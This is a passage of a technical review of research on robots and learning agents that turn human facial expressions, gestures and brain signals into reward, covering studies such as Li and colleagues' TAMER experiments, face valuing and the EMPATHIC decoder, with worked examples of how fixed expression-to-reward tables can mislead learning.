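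The study had four conditions: instruction only, competition only, both and neither. Trainers in the instruction conditions were told that happy and sad faces would also count as positive and negative reward, and that they should make the matching face whenever they pressed a key. Those in the competition conditions saw a leaderboard with the first names, scores and ranks of everyone in their group.

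Only the key presses trained the agent, because Li and colleagues couldn't process facial expressions accurately enough in real time in a museum. They recorded the faces and analysed them later. They excluded 63 people, leaving 498. Most of those excluded had misunderstood the instructions, got stuck and pressed keys at random, or interrupted their relatives.

In the two seconds around each key press, trainers who had been told to perform expressions moved their mouths more than the control group did. Competition increased movement over almost the whole face. Li and colleagues found the clearest difference between the group that only competed and the group that only had the instruction around the eyebrows, which moved more in the competitors.

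Facial movement isn't necessarily informative, so Li and colleagues trained a neural network to predict from each two-second clip whether the trainer had pressed the positive or the negative key. They had 107,395 positive and 99,702 negative presses. They always tested this pooled decoder on people whose faces were not in its training data. The last column gives a likelihood ratio, calculated from their accuracies, that shows how many times as likely the decoder was to predict "negative" for a negative press as for a positive one.

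| Condition | Trainers | Positive presses correct | Negative presses correct | All correct | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 109 | 0.62 | 0.69 | 0.66 | 1.8 |
| Instruction | 100 | 0.65 | 0.73 | 0.70 | 2.1 |
| Competition | 135 | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.73 | 2.8 |
| Both | 154 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.78 | 3.6 |

All four accuracies were significantly better than random guessing, which scored about 0.50. With a ratio of 1.8, one negative reading raises the estimated probability that the trainer disapproves from 10% to 17%. With a ratio of 3.6, the probability rises to 28%.

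Telling people to use their faces raised accuracy by 4 points without a leaderboard and by 5 with one. The leaderboard raised it by 7 points without the instruction and by 8 with it. People who were competing with their families and didn't know their faces might matter were therefore slightly easier to read than people who made faces on purpose without a leaderboard.

Whether a reaction is spontaneous doesn't determine how informative it is. In this study, the least readable faces were spontaneous, but so were the second most readable. How much a face reveals depends partly on the situation that produces it.

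Li and colleagues tested each condition against random guessing but not against the other conditions, so the 3-point gap between competition and instruction could be due to chance. The share of positive presses also differed between groups (the random baseline implies about 42% with instruction only and 58% with both), which makes the overall accuracies hard to compare directly. The likelihood ratios, which don't depend on that share, put the conditions in the same order.

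There are two possible reasons the leaderboard made faces easier to read. The trainers had more at stake, like the tennis players whose expressions followed their feelings fairly closely. The leaderboard also turned four separate tasks into a shared one, which seemed to matter in Fridlund's experiment, where people smiled more when a friend was watching the same video than when no friend was. The study can't separate these explanations. Almost all of the improvement from competition alone was in recognising positive presses, which rose from 0.62 to 0.75, while recognition of negative presses barely changed. Either explanation would fit this result, since people may enjoy success more when it counts and may also show it more when their relatives are involved.

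### Learning from the decoded faces

Li and colleagues then asked whether an agent could learn from facial expressions alone. A new experiment with live faces would have been too expensive, so they ran a simulation. They replaced each key press in the recorded training sessions with the decoder's prediction and trained a new agent on each altered recording. Every 200 time steps, they froze the agent's policy and tested it on 20 games.

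They repeated this with three other kinds of feedback. The first was random. The second was the original key presses, weighted by TAMER's credit assignment, which spreads each press over the recent actions it might refer to. The third was binary key presses, which kept only whether the feedback was positive or negative. A decoder that was right every time would have produced the same feedback as the binary presses.

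In the control, instruction and competition conditions, agents that learned from decoded faces did only a little better than agents that learned from random feedback. In the condition that combined instruction and competition, they reached about 10 points, half the score of about 20 for binary key presses, though Li and colleagues call the two results close. Both scores are low for a game that awards 100 points for finishing a level. When Li trained the agent himself with the keys, it reached 120 points within 12 attempts.

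The poor results in the first three conditions are a little surprising, because random decoder errors would slow learning without changing its direction. Even in the control condition, the decoder recognised 62% of positive presses, so if a person repeatedly praised an action, the decoded feedback would still be positive on average, and TAMER only has to rank the actions correctly. The near-random scores suggest that there were too few presses for the errors to average out, or that the errors clustered in particular people or situations. Li and colleagues note that the timing of the correct guesses matters as well as their number.

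Under all four kinds of feedback, the agents improved early and then got worse. Most trainers began by teaching Mario to run to the right, which finishes the level. They then moved on to tasks such as picking up mushrooms, which earns nothing, and Mario had to unlearn some of the running. Agents that learned from weighted key presses recovered, but those that learned from binary presses did not. A decoder that outputs only "good" or "bad" would therefore have the same limitation even if it were always right. Li and colleagues suggest a decoder that estimates the amount of reward instead.

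The simulation was also easier than real use because Li and colleagues sampled faces only around key presses, when they already knew that the trainer was giving feedback. The decoder never had to recognise when a trainer had no opinion or was smiling at something unrelated to the training, which a robot without buttons would have to do constantly.

Replaying recordings creates a different problem, because the trainers were reacting to an agent that had learned from their key presses, not to the simulated agent. If the simulated agent learned a bad habit from a misread frown, the recorded trainer couldn't react to the habit and correct it. A live trainer could, so learning from faces might work better than in the simulation. It might also work worse, if the trainer got confused or gave up.

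### The price of a clearer signal

Telling trainers to make facial expressions made their faces slightly easier to read in this study, but it also gave them something extra to do. Trainers averaged more than 400 key presses in a quarter of an hour, so they had many expressions to perform. Li and colleagues skipped a practice session because they worried that people would tire of making expressions. They also expected that making expressions would distract trainers from the keys and cause them to train worse agents.

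They did not measure effort. Trainers with the instruction pressed the keys about as often as those without it, so there's no sign that the extra task reduced their key presses. But the sessions were short, and in every condition feedback rose at the start and then fell sharply. Trainers who stop pressing keys because they have lost interest will probably stop making facial expressions for the robot too.

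A performed smile is explicit feedback, so it takes as much of the teacher's attention as pressing a button, and it is less reliable. The agent received every key press correctly, while the decoder misread 22% of them in its best condition. Performing for the robot makes most sense when a person's hands are full or no button is within reach. It also gives the person more control over what the robot learns, including the ability to mislead it.

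Performed expressions are easier to collect as training data than spontaneous ones, because people can produce hundreds of them on request, already labelled, but they may be a different signal. For example, a decoder trained on the acted frustration in Hoque and colleagues' experiment would have misread the smiles of people who were really frustrated. Li and colleagues' accuracies don't show whether a decoder trained on performed expressions would work on people who aren't performing. Cui and colleagues kept their instructions to participants neutral.

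Raising the stakes appears to be the better way to get readable facial expressions, since competition improved accuracy more than instruction did and required no acting. A home robot can't set up a competition every time it needs feedback, but some of its mistakes will matter more to the person than others, and a dropped glass should produce a more informative expression than a spoon in the wrong drawer.

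## Turning expressions into reward by fixed rules

Li and colleagues used more than 200,000 key presses to train a network to interpret faces. Designers of earlier systems had no such data, so they assigned each expression a value in advance. In the simplest design, software finds a face in the camera image, classifies its expression and looks up that expression's value in a table. A happy face might be +1, a neutral one 0 and a sad one −1. The program then adds this value to the reward the robot already gets from its task.

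Broekens (2007), in *Affect and Learning*, used a person's facial expressions to help a simulated robot learn a task in a simple grid-like world. The person watched the robot, and the program converted positive expressions into extra reward and negative ones into punishment. According to Li and colleagues, the expressions had fixed values, and nine stickers on the person's face helped the software recognise them. The robot learned significantly faster with these reactions than without them. Broekens concludes more cautiously that affect can help learning "in some cases".

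### The weight on the social term

The result is a composite reward:

R(s, a) = R_task(s, a) + w × F(e)

Here e is the expression that follows action a, F is the designer's table, and w is a weight that sets how much expressions count. When a task gives reward only at the end, the robot can learn from a smile halfway through that it is on the right track. But the added term can also change which action is best.

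Take an invented robot that carries drinks. It can cut close behind someone's chair, which earns 10 points for speed, or make a detour, which earns 7. It can also stop and play a tune, which earns nothing. The person grimaces at a quarter of the close passes, smiles at a quarter of the detours, and smiles at every tune. The average total reward is then:

| Weight w | Cut close | Detour | Play a tune |
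|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.75 | 7.25 | 1 |
| 7 | 8.25 | 8.75 | 7 |
| 10 | 7.5 | 9.5 | 10 |

Below a weight of 6, the robot ignores the grimaces. Above about 9.3, it stops delivering drinks and plays tunes. The useful range is narrow because the person reacts visibly to only a quarter of the passes and detours. If she reacted to all of them, the detour would be best at any weight above 1.5, and the robot would never switch to playing tunes. Barrett says angry people scowl about a quarter of the time, so a designer who sets the weight by hand can't assume that people will react every time.

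### A chess companion and a Spanish tutor

*Modelling Empathy in Social Robotic Companions* (Leite, Pereira and colleagues, 2012) describes a robot that plays chess with children and adapts its empathic responses to each child. The robot estimates the child's valence (how positive or negative the child feels) from visual cues and the state of the game. A multi-armed bandit algorithm then chooses the response. It tries the options and increasingly favours those that have produced the highest rewards. The reward is the change in valence from before the response to after it.

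Using the change in a child's expression score as the reward corrects for some differences between children. On a scale from −100 to 100, a gloomy child who goes from −40 to −10 gives a reward of 30, while a cheerful child who goes from 60 to 65 gives a reward of only 5, despite looking happier throughout. But bad moods also pass without help, so if the robot offers comfort mostly when a child looks unhappy, even a useless comment will often come just before an improvement. The algorithm can still rank the comments correctly if it tries them all in similar situations.

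Li and colleagues report that a preliminary study with 40 children found a positive effect of the robot's empathic behaviour, but that doesn't establish how much the bandit's choices added. One reason to want such choices is that poorly chosen empathic behaviour risks having the opposite effect, as Leite, Castellano and colleagues (2012) warn in *Modelling Empathic Behaviour in a Robotic Game Companion for Children*. They also suggest that the right amount depends partly on the child.

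Gordon, Spaulding and colleagues (2016), in *Affective Personalization of a Social Robot Tutor for Children's Second Language Skills*, tested a similar idea for two months in three preschool classrooms. Children aged three to five played a Spanish vocabulary game on a tablet with a furry robot about the size of a teddy bear. Commercial software on a phone beside the robot estimated each child's valence, from −100 to 100, and engagement, from 0 to 100. The robot's reward was:

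r = 0.4 × (valence + 100)/2 + 0.6 × engagement

After each part of the game, the robot chose between six emotional responses and doing nothing. The responses included an excited "Woo hoo, you're trying so hard!" and a yawn with "I'm tired." Its choice depended on the child's valence and engagement, whether the child had just used the tablet, and whether the last answer was right. At first the robot mostly mirrored the child's mood. It then adjusted its choices with Sarsa, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that keeps a value Q(s, a) for each action in each state and updates it after every step:

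Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α × [r + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

The term in square brackets is what the robot got, including the estimated value of its next state and action, minus what it had predicted. The learning rate α sets how far one experience moves the estimate. Gordon and colleagues reduced it from 0.5 in the first session to 0.1 in the last three.

Whether the robot should yawn more or less depends on the two weights, and the right weights can't be determined from the children's expressions. After the robot yawned, the children's valence rose and their engagement fell. Suppose valence rises by 15 points and engagement falls by 6. With the weights that Gordon and colleagues chose, the reward changes by 0.2 × 15 − 0.6 × 6 = −0.6, so the robot should yawn less. With equal weights, it changes by 0.25 × 15 − 0.5 × 6 = +0.75, so the robot should yawn more.

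None of the robot's other non-verbal behaviours significantly changed engagement. Because engagement made up the larger part of the reward, most of the reward for those behaviours was probably noise.

Gordon and colleagues analysed data from 18 of the 34 children who took part, half with the learning robot and half with one that kept its initial policy. They excluded seven children who completed fewer than three sessions and nine who were still learning English and did not follow the spoken directions. Between the first and last sessions, average valence rose by 7 points with the learning robot and fell by 18 with the other, a statistically significant difference. But the groups did not differ significantly in either session alone, so some of the 25-point gap may come from different starting levels. Valence was also part of the reward, so the result shows that the robot could raise a measure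 it was rewarded for, but not that it taught the children better.

The robot's policy was still changing after seven sessions of a few minutes each. The robot also never detected a lasting negative mood, so it could not learn how to respond to one.

### Robots that learn which jokes work

A fixed rule works best when the smile is itself the goal. Weber, Ritschel and colleagues (2018), in *How to Shape the Humor of a Robot*, built a robot that learns a listener's sense of humour from laughs and smiles alone. It had 108 jokes of three types, 19 grimaces and 23 sounds, which it could also combine. Software estimated the probability that the listener was smiling or laughing, and the reward was:

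R = ½ × average smile + ½ × average laughter

An average smile probability of 0.6 and an average laughter of 0.2 would give a joke a reward of 0.4. The averages start at the punchline because earlier research found that reactions peak just after it. The laughter average excludes moments when the software detected no laughter, so the silence around a short laugh doesn't lower the average.

Weber and colleagues acknowledge that laughter has many meanings in conversation. Right after a punchline, though, it most likely signals amusement, which is what the robot is meant to produce. A listener who smiles politely at a bad joke will cause the robot to be rewarded wrongly, but the only harm is that it may tell another bad joke.

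In a study with 24 people, the learning robot did significantly better than a version that didn't learn. Listeners also seemed to form an opinion of the robot early and not change it easily. This is a problem for the method because the robot starts by trying every category once, including ones the listener will hate. Ritschel and André (2018), in *Shaping a social robot's humor with Natural Language Generation*, outline a version that generates humour in real time and still learns from social signals.

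### Amusement scored as praise

Outside comedy, people often smile at things they don't want repeated. Suppose a kitchen robot loses one point for dropping a jar and none for putting it away neatly. Its owner laughs at 40% of the drops and smiles at 10% of the neat placements. If the table scores laughs and smiles as +1 and the weight is 5, a drop earns −1 + 5 × 0.4 = 1 point on average and a neat placement earns 5 × 0.1 = 0.5, so the robot learns to drop jars.

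The error is in the table that turns expressions into reward. A more accurate smile detector wouldn't fix it, because the owner really was laughing. More data would only strengthen the robot's estimate that dropping jars earns reward.

The problem can also occur in real interactions. In Kirstein and colleagues' toolbox experiment, a table that assigned +1 to a smile would have rewarded the robot more often for failing to react than for its first response.

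A designer could add a condition, such as counting a smile only when the task has gone well. But the robot would then need another way to detect whether the task has gone well, which is what the smile was supposed to indicate. The condition is useful only for learning preferences that the task reward doesn't cover, such as which of two safe routes the owner likes better.

### Face valuing

In *Face valuing* (Veeriah, Pilarski and Sutton, 2016), the user's face was part of the agent's state, rather than being converted into reward by a fixed table. The only non-zero reward was −5, which the agent received when the user pressed a button. The agent had to learn from these presses which expressions predicted fewer of them.

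The task was a simulation inspired by prosthetic arms, in which a powered hand needs a suitable grip for each object. The agent chose a grip at a starting station and then moved towards the object one step at a time. A button press took away 5 points and forced the agent back to the station. Moving and finishing earned no points, so the highest possible score was 0, which the agent got if it never provoked a press.

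Ten times a second, software located 68 points on the user's face, and the agent received the 23 around the eyebrows and mouth. It had no information about the object or the current grip. It learned with a version of Sarsa that also credits earlier steps, and it did not discount later rewards.

Suppose the agent moves forward while the user looks neutral, and the user presses the button. With a learning rate of 0.1, and ignoring the value of later steps, the value of moving forward at a neutral face drops from 0 to −0.5. A second press lowers it to −0.95. Moving forward at a smile brings no presses, so its value stays near 0 and the agent comes to prefer it. Sarsa also carries values back to earlier steps. If a frown usually comes shortly before a press, the agent learns to associate the frown with a loss and can change course before the user reaches for the button.

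In face valuing, the agent learns the value of each expression and only the −5 for a press is fixed, although Li and colleagues describe the method as mapping expressions to predefined numbers. Because these values are learned, a person who laughs at failures could use the method, as long as the laugh looks different from an approving smile. If the two look the same, the agent cannot tell them apart, because it sees only the face.

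One trained user compared this agent with another that received identity codes for the grip and the object but no face data. The user did not know which agent was running. With only two grips to choose from, the agent without face data did better because it could quickly learn the right pairings from button presses. With more grips and objects, the face-valuing agent usually learned faster and needed fewer presses. The hardest test had five grips and 15 rounds, each with a new object. Over five runs, the user pressed the button an average of 623.6 times per run for the agent without face data (about 42 per object) and 137.4 times for the face-valuing agent (about 9 per object).

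That test was very difficult for the agent that didn't use the face. The correct grip was the one as wide as the object, but the agent received only an identity code, and no object appeared twice. It could memorise which grip went with which code, but this didn't help with a new object. An agent that received the widths might have learned to match them, and would then have needed few presses and no camera.

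The face-valuing agent learned to keep switching grips until the user looked pleased, and then to move forward. It didn't learn which grip suited which object. This strategy transfers to any object, but the user has to watch and react every time, even if the agent has grasped the object before. A TAMER agent, by contrast, can keep using what it has learned after the trainer stops giving feedback.

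Veeriah and colleagues told the user to be as expressive as possible and to show pleasure or displeasure with simple, repeatable expressions, so the expressions were explicit feedback rather than spontaneous reactions. The experiment shows that an agent can use button presses to learn one cooperative person's signals. It is less clear whether an agent could do the same with spontaneous reactions. The researchers call their results preliminary, and they expected a physical robot to draw stronger expressions than their simulation did.

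### Vision-language models in place of the table

A lookup table receives only the name of an expression, while a vision-language model can receive video of both the laugh and the broken jar. The model's descriptions of the whole scene, like those Gemini generated for Hong and colleagues, could replace the classifier and its fixed list of expressions. To train a robot, a designer would still have to turn each description into a number, for instance by prompting the model to rate the person's satisfaction from −1 to 1.

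Such a rating could distinguish a laugh at a joke from a laugh at a broken jar. But a model might give the broken jar a low score without using the face, because most people dislike broken jars. The robot would then learn what people usually want instead of what its owner wants. Designers could check for this by covering the face in the video and seeing whether the scores change.

Robot researchers already use vision-language models to produce rewards. *RoboReward* (2026) presents general-purpose vision-language reward models, and *Large Reward Models* (2026) uses them to generate rewards online, while the robot is learning. A model that judges whether the robot has completed its task would replace R_task in the composite reward. To replace F(e), a model would have to judge what a particular onlooker thinks.

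*GIVE* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses people's gestures without turning them into a reward. The system builds on a vision-language-action model, which takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs robot movements. It draws the bones of the person's hand and a ray from the fingertip onto the robot's camera image, and gives the model a written description of the gesture and the task. If someone points at one of three cups and gives a vague instruction, the gesture can determine which cup the robot picks up. This method suits pointing, which identifies an object, but a robot given even a perfect description of a wince would still have to work out what it should have done instead.

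## Learning to decode reactions into reward and transfer to new tasks

A designer who assigns a reward value to each facial expression by hand has to guess the value for a smile. Instead, a program can learn which reactions go with which rewards from recordings of people watching an agent do a task with known rewards. This works only if the viewers care about the same rewards, so Cui and colleagues paid them according to the agent's score.

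The EMPATHIC framework, short for "Evaluative MaPping for Affective Task-learning via Human Implicit Cues", has two stages. In stage one, people watch an agent whose score determines their pay, and the researchers train a decoder to predict the rewards from the recorded reactions. In stage two, someone watches an agent that isn't given the reward function, and the agent uses the decoder's output to infer what that person wants.

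The decoder's input contains only the person's reactions, not the state of the task or the agent's actions. If the input also included the game screen, the network could learn that picking up a passenger earns points and hitting a car loses them, and then predict every reward without using the face. Such a decoder would be useless in a task without passengers or cars. Without the state, the network has to rely on the face, so researchers can use the same decoder in another task. But the decoder then can't use context to tell an annoyed frown from a frown of concentration.

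### Paying people to care about the score

The training task was Robotaxi, a game in which a bus drives around an 8-by-8 grid. The bus gets a reward of +6 for picking up a passenger, −1 for hitting a roadblock and −5 for hitting a parked car. The map starts with two of each. Each one disappears when the bus reaches it, and another of the same kind soon appears elsewhere.

Each participant started with $12 in poker chips and paid $4 to lease a bus for each of three episodes. Each point was worth a dollar, so a passenger earned the participant $6 and a parked car cost $5. The researchers added or removed chips after each episode and exchanged the remaining chips for a gift card at the end. Participants drove the bus themselves in a practice episode, so they understood the game before they watched the agent play.

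Cui and colleagues deliberately made the bus drive badly. After each pick-up, it randomly chose to go for passengers, roadblocks or parked cars, and at every step it had a 10% chance of choosing again. They hoped that the sudden changes of course would surprise people and make them react more. They also let people choose how their bus looked, hoping that this would make them more invested in its success. They were guessing that these features would help, but Li and colleagues' museum study also suggests that when people have something at stake, their reactions are easier to interpret.

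Seventeen people watched the bus in an isolated room. To keep their reactions implicit, the researchers told them that their "reactions are being recorded for research purposes" but didn't explain how they would use the recordings. Cui and colleagues believe theirs was the first system to try to learn from people who hadn't been told to teach or react. The participants still knew they were being recorded, which matters if Fridlund is right about imagined audiences. Thirteen had also studied AI, so some may have guessed the purpose.

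Payment doesn't guarantee that someone's reaction matches the reward. A participant might laugh when the bus hits a parked car, even though the crash costs her $5. But her laugh is labeled −5 in the decoder's training data, so if many people laugh at crashes, the decoder can learn that laughter sometimes accompanies a loss.

### Could people do the decoder's job?

Before building the decoder, the six researchers tested whether they could infer the rewards themselves. Each watched a shortened episode from every participant, with the game and the participant's face side by side. Coloured squares hid what the objects were, and the researcher ranked the three colours from most to least rewarding.

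They scored each ranking against the correct one with Kendall's tau, which ranges from −1 for a reversed order to 1 for an identical one. Random guessing scores 0 on average. Three objects form three pairs, so tau is the number of pairs in the right order minus the number in the wrong order, divided by three. Someone who correctly puts passengers first but swaps roadblocks and parked cars gets two pairs right and one wrong, for a tau of 1/3.

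Cui and colleagues' six "human proxies" averaged a tau of 0.209, which means they ordered about 60% of pairs correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. Their individual averages ranged from −0.176 to 0.569. Five scored above 0, but only the best, who ordered about 78% of pairs correctly, clearly beat chance (p = 0.004, against a threshold of 0.0083 to correct for testing six people).

The faces therefore contained some information about the rewards, but most of the researchers could not use it reliably, even though they knew the game and its three possible rewards. Human performance is also a poor upper limit for a decoder, because a program that learns from many labelled examples might find patterns that people miss.

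### Smiles that didn't track the score

The proxies said seven gestures had helped them: smiles, pouts, raised eyebrows, frowns, nods, head shakes and eye rolls. Two of the researchers then watched the videos without seeing the game and marked when each gesture began and ended. They also marked whether each gesture looked positive, negative or neutral.

Frowns were associated with losses and nods with gains. Smiles made up a large share of the gestures but did not correlate strongly with either good or bad events. Cui and colleagues point out that this contradicts several earlier studies, which assumed that a smile is always positive feedback. They allow that the finding may be specific to their task, but people in Hoque's frustration experiment and Kirstein's toolbox experiment also smiled when things went wrong.

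People's gestures also looked similar after a roadblock and after a parked car, although the penalty for the car was five times as large. A single gesture could help separate gains from losses, but it was little help in estimating the size of a loss.

### From video to three probabilities

The decoder takes as input the action units and head pose that OpenFace 2.0 measures in each video frame. Head position depends on where the camera is, so Cui and colleagues subtract a running average and keep only the changes. They then apply a Fourier transform to the last 50 frames, which separates a movement into slow and fast oscillations and measures the strength of each. Nodding tilts the head up and down at a fairly regular rate, so it shows up as a strong oscillation at that rate. A head shake produces a similar pattern, but from side to side.

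Next, the program combines groups of consecutive frames by keeping the highest value of each feature. If the brow-lowering scores in four frames are 0.1, 0.2, 1.8 and 0.3, the combined frame gets 1.8. An average would be 0.6, which could hide a brief frown. The best version of the decoder uses thirteen of these combined frames, starting at the event, so it has to wait for the person to react before it can make a prediction.

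A neural network compresses the action-unit features into 64 numbers and the head-motion features into 32. It joins the two lists, passes them through several more layers and outputs three probabilities, one each for +6, −1 and −5. During training, the network adjusts its weights to reduce a loss, which is a measure of how wrong its outputs are:

L = −log p(correct reward) − λ₁ log p(correct sign) + λ₂ ‖a − o‖

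The reward term, −log p(correct reward), is 0 if the network gives the correct reward a probability of 1, and it grows as that probability falls. This is the standard loss for training a classifier, but it does not account for the distance between rewards. If the correct reward is −5, putting probability on −1 raises the loss as much as putting the same probability on +6, even though −1 is closer to −5.

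The sign term corrects for this by treating −1 and −5 as a single negative class. Suppose the bus has hit a parked car, which gives a reward of −5. One network gives −5 a probability of 0.2 and −1 a probability of 0.7, while another gives −5 a probability of 0.2 and +6 a probability of 0.7. The reward term is 1.61 for both. If the probability of a negative reward is the sum of the probabilities of −1 and −5, it is 0.9 for the first network and 0.3 for the second. The sign term's weight, λ₁, was 2 in the best version, so the term adds 0.21 for the first network and 2.41 for the second.

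The gesture term also trains the network to predict the researchers' marks. The list a uses zeros and ones to record which gestures and sentiments the researchers marked in each combined frame, o is the network's prediction of that list, and ‖a − o‖ is the distance between them. The weight λ₂ was 1. Predicting these marks should help the network learn useful features from a small dataset. The marks are needed only for training, so nobody has to label the faces of later users.

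The researchers also tried training a network directly on the video, without OpenFace, but it learned only how common each reward was. They suspect they had too little data and hadn't been able to tune the network properly. A decoder that used both action units and head motion had a lower loss than one that used either alone.

Networks trained to predict other quantities, such as whether an action was the best available or how much worse it was than the best one, also failed. They memorised the training data and did no better on new data than a constant guess. One likely reason is that successive moments can have different labels even though the person's face has barely changed. The successful decoder avoids this problem because it learns only from moments when the bus hits something, which usually have uneventful steps between them, but this means it was never trained to recognise uneventful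 moments.

### From reactions to a reward function

The agent uses the decoder to choose between the six possible ways of matching the three kinds of object to +6, −1 and −5. Let m be one of these rankings, q the kind of object the bus has just hit, and x the person's reaction. Bayes' rule gives the probability of a ranking after one pick-up:

P(m | q, x) = P(q | x, m) × P(m | x) / P(q | x)

Two of these terms are easy to deal with. A frown indicates that something bad happened, but it doesn't indicate which object is bad unless you know what the bus hit. So the reaction alone favours no ranking, and P(m | x) is just P(m), the agent's belief before the pick-up. The denominator, P(q | x), is the same for all six rankings and only rescales them so that they add up to 1. This leaves:

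P(m | q, x) ∝ P(q | x, m) × P(m)

The decoder provides P(q | x, m). For example, if the bus has just picked up a passenger, P(q | x, m) is the decoder's probability for +6 under a ranking where passengers are worth +6, and its probability for −5 under a ranking where they are worth −5.

Suppose the bus picks up a passenger, then hits a parked car and then a roadblock, and the decoder produces these invented outputs:

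| Bus hits | Probability of +6 | Probability of −1 | Probability of −5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passenger | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Parked car | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Roadblock | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

The decoder gets the roadblock wrong, perhaps because the person smiled at it. The agent starts with equal belief in the six rankings, so it only has to multiply the three relevant probabilities for each ranking and divide by the total, which is 0.234:

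| Passenger | Roadblock | Parked car | Product | Belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +6 | −1 | −5 | 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.075 | 32% |
| −1 | +6 | −5 | 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.060 | 26% |
| +6 | −5 | −1 | 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.045 | 19% |
| −5 | +6 | −1 | 0.2 × 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.024 | 10% |
| −1 | −5 | +6 | 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.018 | 8% |
| −5 | −1 | +6 | 0.2 × 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.012 | 5% |

The correct ranking is the most probable despite the smile. Passengers and roadblocks both look like +6, but only one of them can be, and the evidence for passengers is stronger. If the same three readings occurred twice more, and the readings were independent, belief in the correct ranking would rise to 56%.

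The list of six rankings makes the problem much easier. A home robot has no such list, because nobody can tell it in advance that its owner has exactly three levels of satisfaction, each tied to one kind of event.

Cui and colleagues tested the decoder on one held-out episode from each participant. It ranked the objects significantly better than chance (p = 0.0024), and still did so without the gesture term, though less decisively (p = 0.0207). With a few exceptions, the decoder did badly on the same participants whom the human proxies had found hard to read, which suggests that some people showed less in their reactions. All of these participants had other episodes in the training data, so the test doesn't measure how well the decoder works on people it wasn't trained on.

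The researchers also tested whether the agent could recover from a wrong initial belief. They started it from six different beliefs and fed it decoder outputs from the held-out episodes. The agent found the correct ranking in four cases. The hardest starting point was a 90% belief in the ranking that puts passengers first but swaps roadblocks and parked cars, as you would expect if people react similarly to the two losses.

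### Live learning with new observers

Li's agents learned from recordings, so the trainer couldn't respond to what they had learned. Cui and colleagues ran live trials with ten people who had not contributed training data. While each person watched, the agent updated its belief about the six rankings after each reaction and drove according to the most probable one. If it wrongly ranked roadblocks highest, it would start seeking them out, and the person could react to that.

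In 9 of the 10 runs, the agent scored better than a random policy. In 7, it ended up giving the highest probability to the rankings that lead to the best driving. Two of the six rankings put passengers first, so if those are the ones that lead to the best driving, a random guess would pick one of them in about 3 of 10 runs. But the agent was often unsure, and its belief settled firmly on the two passengers-first rankings in only 3 runs.

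The researchers ran the trials during the COVID-19 pandemic, testing their friends at home. They did not pay their friends or give them a practice drive, and they suspect that both changes made the results worse. If so, people's reactions can be readable even without money at stake, which would be encouraging for ordinary use. But the researchers' friends may have been more interested in the bus than a typical user would be, and ten short runs are too few to give a precise success rate.

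### Transfer to a robot arm

Cui and colleagues then tested the Robotaxi decoder on the can-sorting robot. Fourteen of the original participants each watched seven episodes from a set of eight. The researchers had manually guided the arm to program every movement in advance. Each episode lasted less than 20 seconds and contained at most one reward or penalty.

The researchers had to make two changes for the new task. Its reward values were different, so they trained the decoder only to tell positive from negative, instead of making a three-way prediction. A reaction to the arm could also be spread over a long movement, such as reaching for a bottle, lifting it and carrying it across the table. The decoder's window was too short to cover this, so they averaged its "positivity score" over the whole episode.

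Averaging the scores across participants gave a ranking of the eight movements that agreed with the true rewards with a tau of 0.70 (p = 0.034). The highest average score was 0.163, for a movement in which the arm handled a red bottle and then a can, and the lowest was 0.045, for one with a white box. If these scores are read as probabilities, the decoder gave even the top-ranked movement only about a 16% chance of being good. Because the order carried over to the new task but the scale did not, a robot could use this decoder to choose between two movements, but not to decide whether either was good enough.

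The decoder had never been trained on a robot arm, so the result is evidence that some reactions to gains and losses are similar across tasks. But the training data included the same participants, so the decoder may have learned their individual habits. The live Robotaxi trials tested new people on the old task, and the sorting test used people from the training data on a new task. Neither tested new people on a new task, as would happen when someone takes a robot home.

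The significant result also depends on combining the reactions of 14 people to the same movement. A household robot has only a few people to learn from, though it could average over many days instead. Robotaxi and can sorting are also fairly similar, since in both an agent collects objects that earn or lose money. Cui and colleagues note that the actions in their tasks have few long-term consequences. In a task such as cooking, a person might be pleased with a step that ruins the meal an hour later.

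Most of the participants were computer science students between 18 and 28, and they had nothing to do except watch. In contrast, *Signal or 'Noise'* (2026), a study of a robot used in public, found that people smiled and talked in response to their companions, their phones and passers-by as well as the robot. They also reacted when the robot did its job correctly. Only about half of the 732 sentences they spoke were relevant to the robot or its task. The EMPATHIC decoder would treat a smile at a phone message as evidence about the robot, because its training data contained few such distractions.

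### Decoders for brain signals

Some later researchers also trained decoders on known performance, but used brain signals instead of faces. Brain signals aren't social cues, but decoding them raises the same problem of transfer to new people and tasks. In *Towards Reinforcement Learning from Neural Feedback*, Santaniello, Russell and colleagues (2025) recorded 25 people with functional near-infrared spectroscopy (fNIRS), in which a headband shines infrared light into the forehead to measure changes in blood flow at the front of the brain.

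Participants watched or controlled a simulated robot arm, a spacecraft in the game Lunar Lander, or the bird in Flappy Bird. When they only watched, the agent started each episode well and might switch to bad actions at a random point. The researchers therefore knew which moments were good and bad, and trained decoders to tell them apart. They measured performance with the F1 score, which combines the share of the decoder's detections that are correct with the share of real cases it finds. A perfect decoder scores 1, and random guessing scored 0.50 here.

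| Task | People in the training data | New people | New people after calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot arm, watching | 0.72 | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| Robot arm, controlling | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.56 |
| Lunar Lander, watching | 0.61 | 0.45 | 0.56 |
| Lunar Lander, controlling | 0.62 | 0.52 | 0.54 |
| Flappy Bird, watching | 0.67 | 0.44 | 0.52 |
| Flappy Bird, controlling | 0.66 | 0.46 | 0.57 |

The decoders did no better than chance on new people, with an average score of 0.49. Calibrating them on about a fifth of a new person's data raised the average to 0.55. Santaniello and colleagues describe this as an improvement of nearly 17%, though the average rose by only 0.06.

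Some of the drop may come from how the decoder was tested. It labels windows of roughly 5 to 7 seconds that start 1 or 2 seconds apart, so neighbouring windows share most of their data. Unless the researchers kept neighbouring windows together when they split the data, they tested the decoder on near-copies of its training examples, which would inflate the scores for familiar people. Cui's test on familiar people is stricter in this respect because it held back whole episodes.

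*Mapping Neural Signals to Agent Performance* (2025), an earlier paper on fNIRS decoders, also reports that most models struggled to transfer between people, and between tasks as well. This looks worse than the can-sorting result, but the tests differ in difficulty. Cui and colleagues had to put eight movements in order after averaging over many moments and people, which cancels out a lot of noise. An fNIRS decoder that labels a few seconds of one person's data can't average this way.

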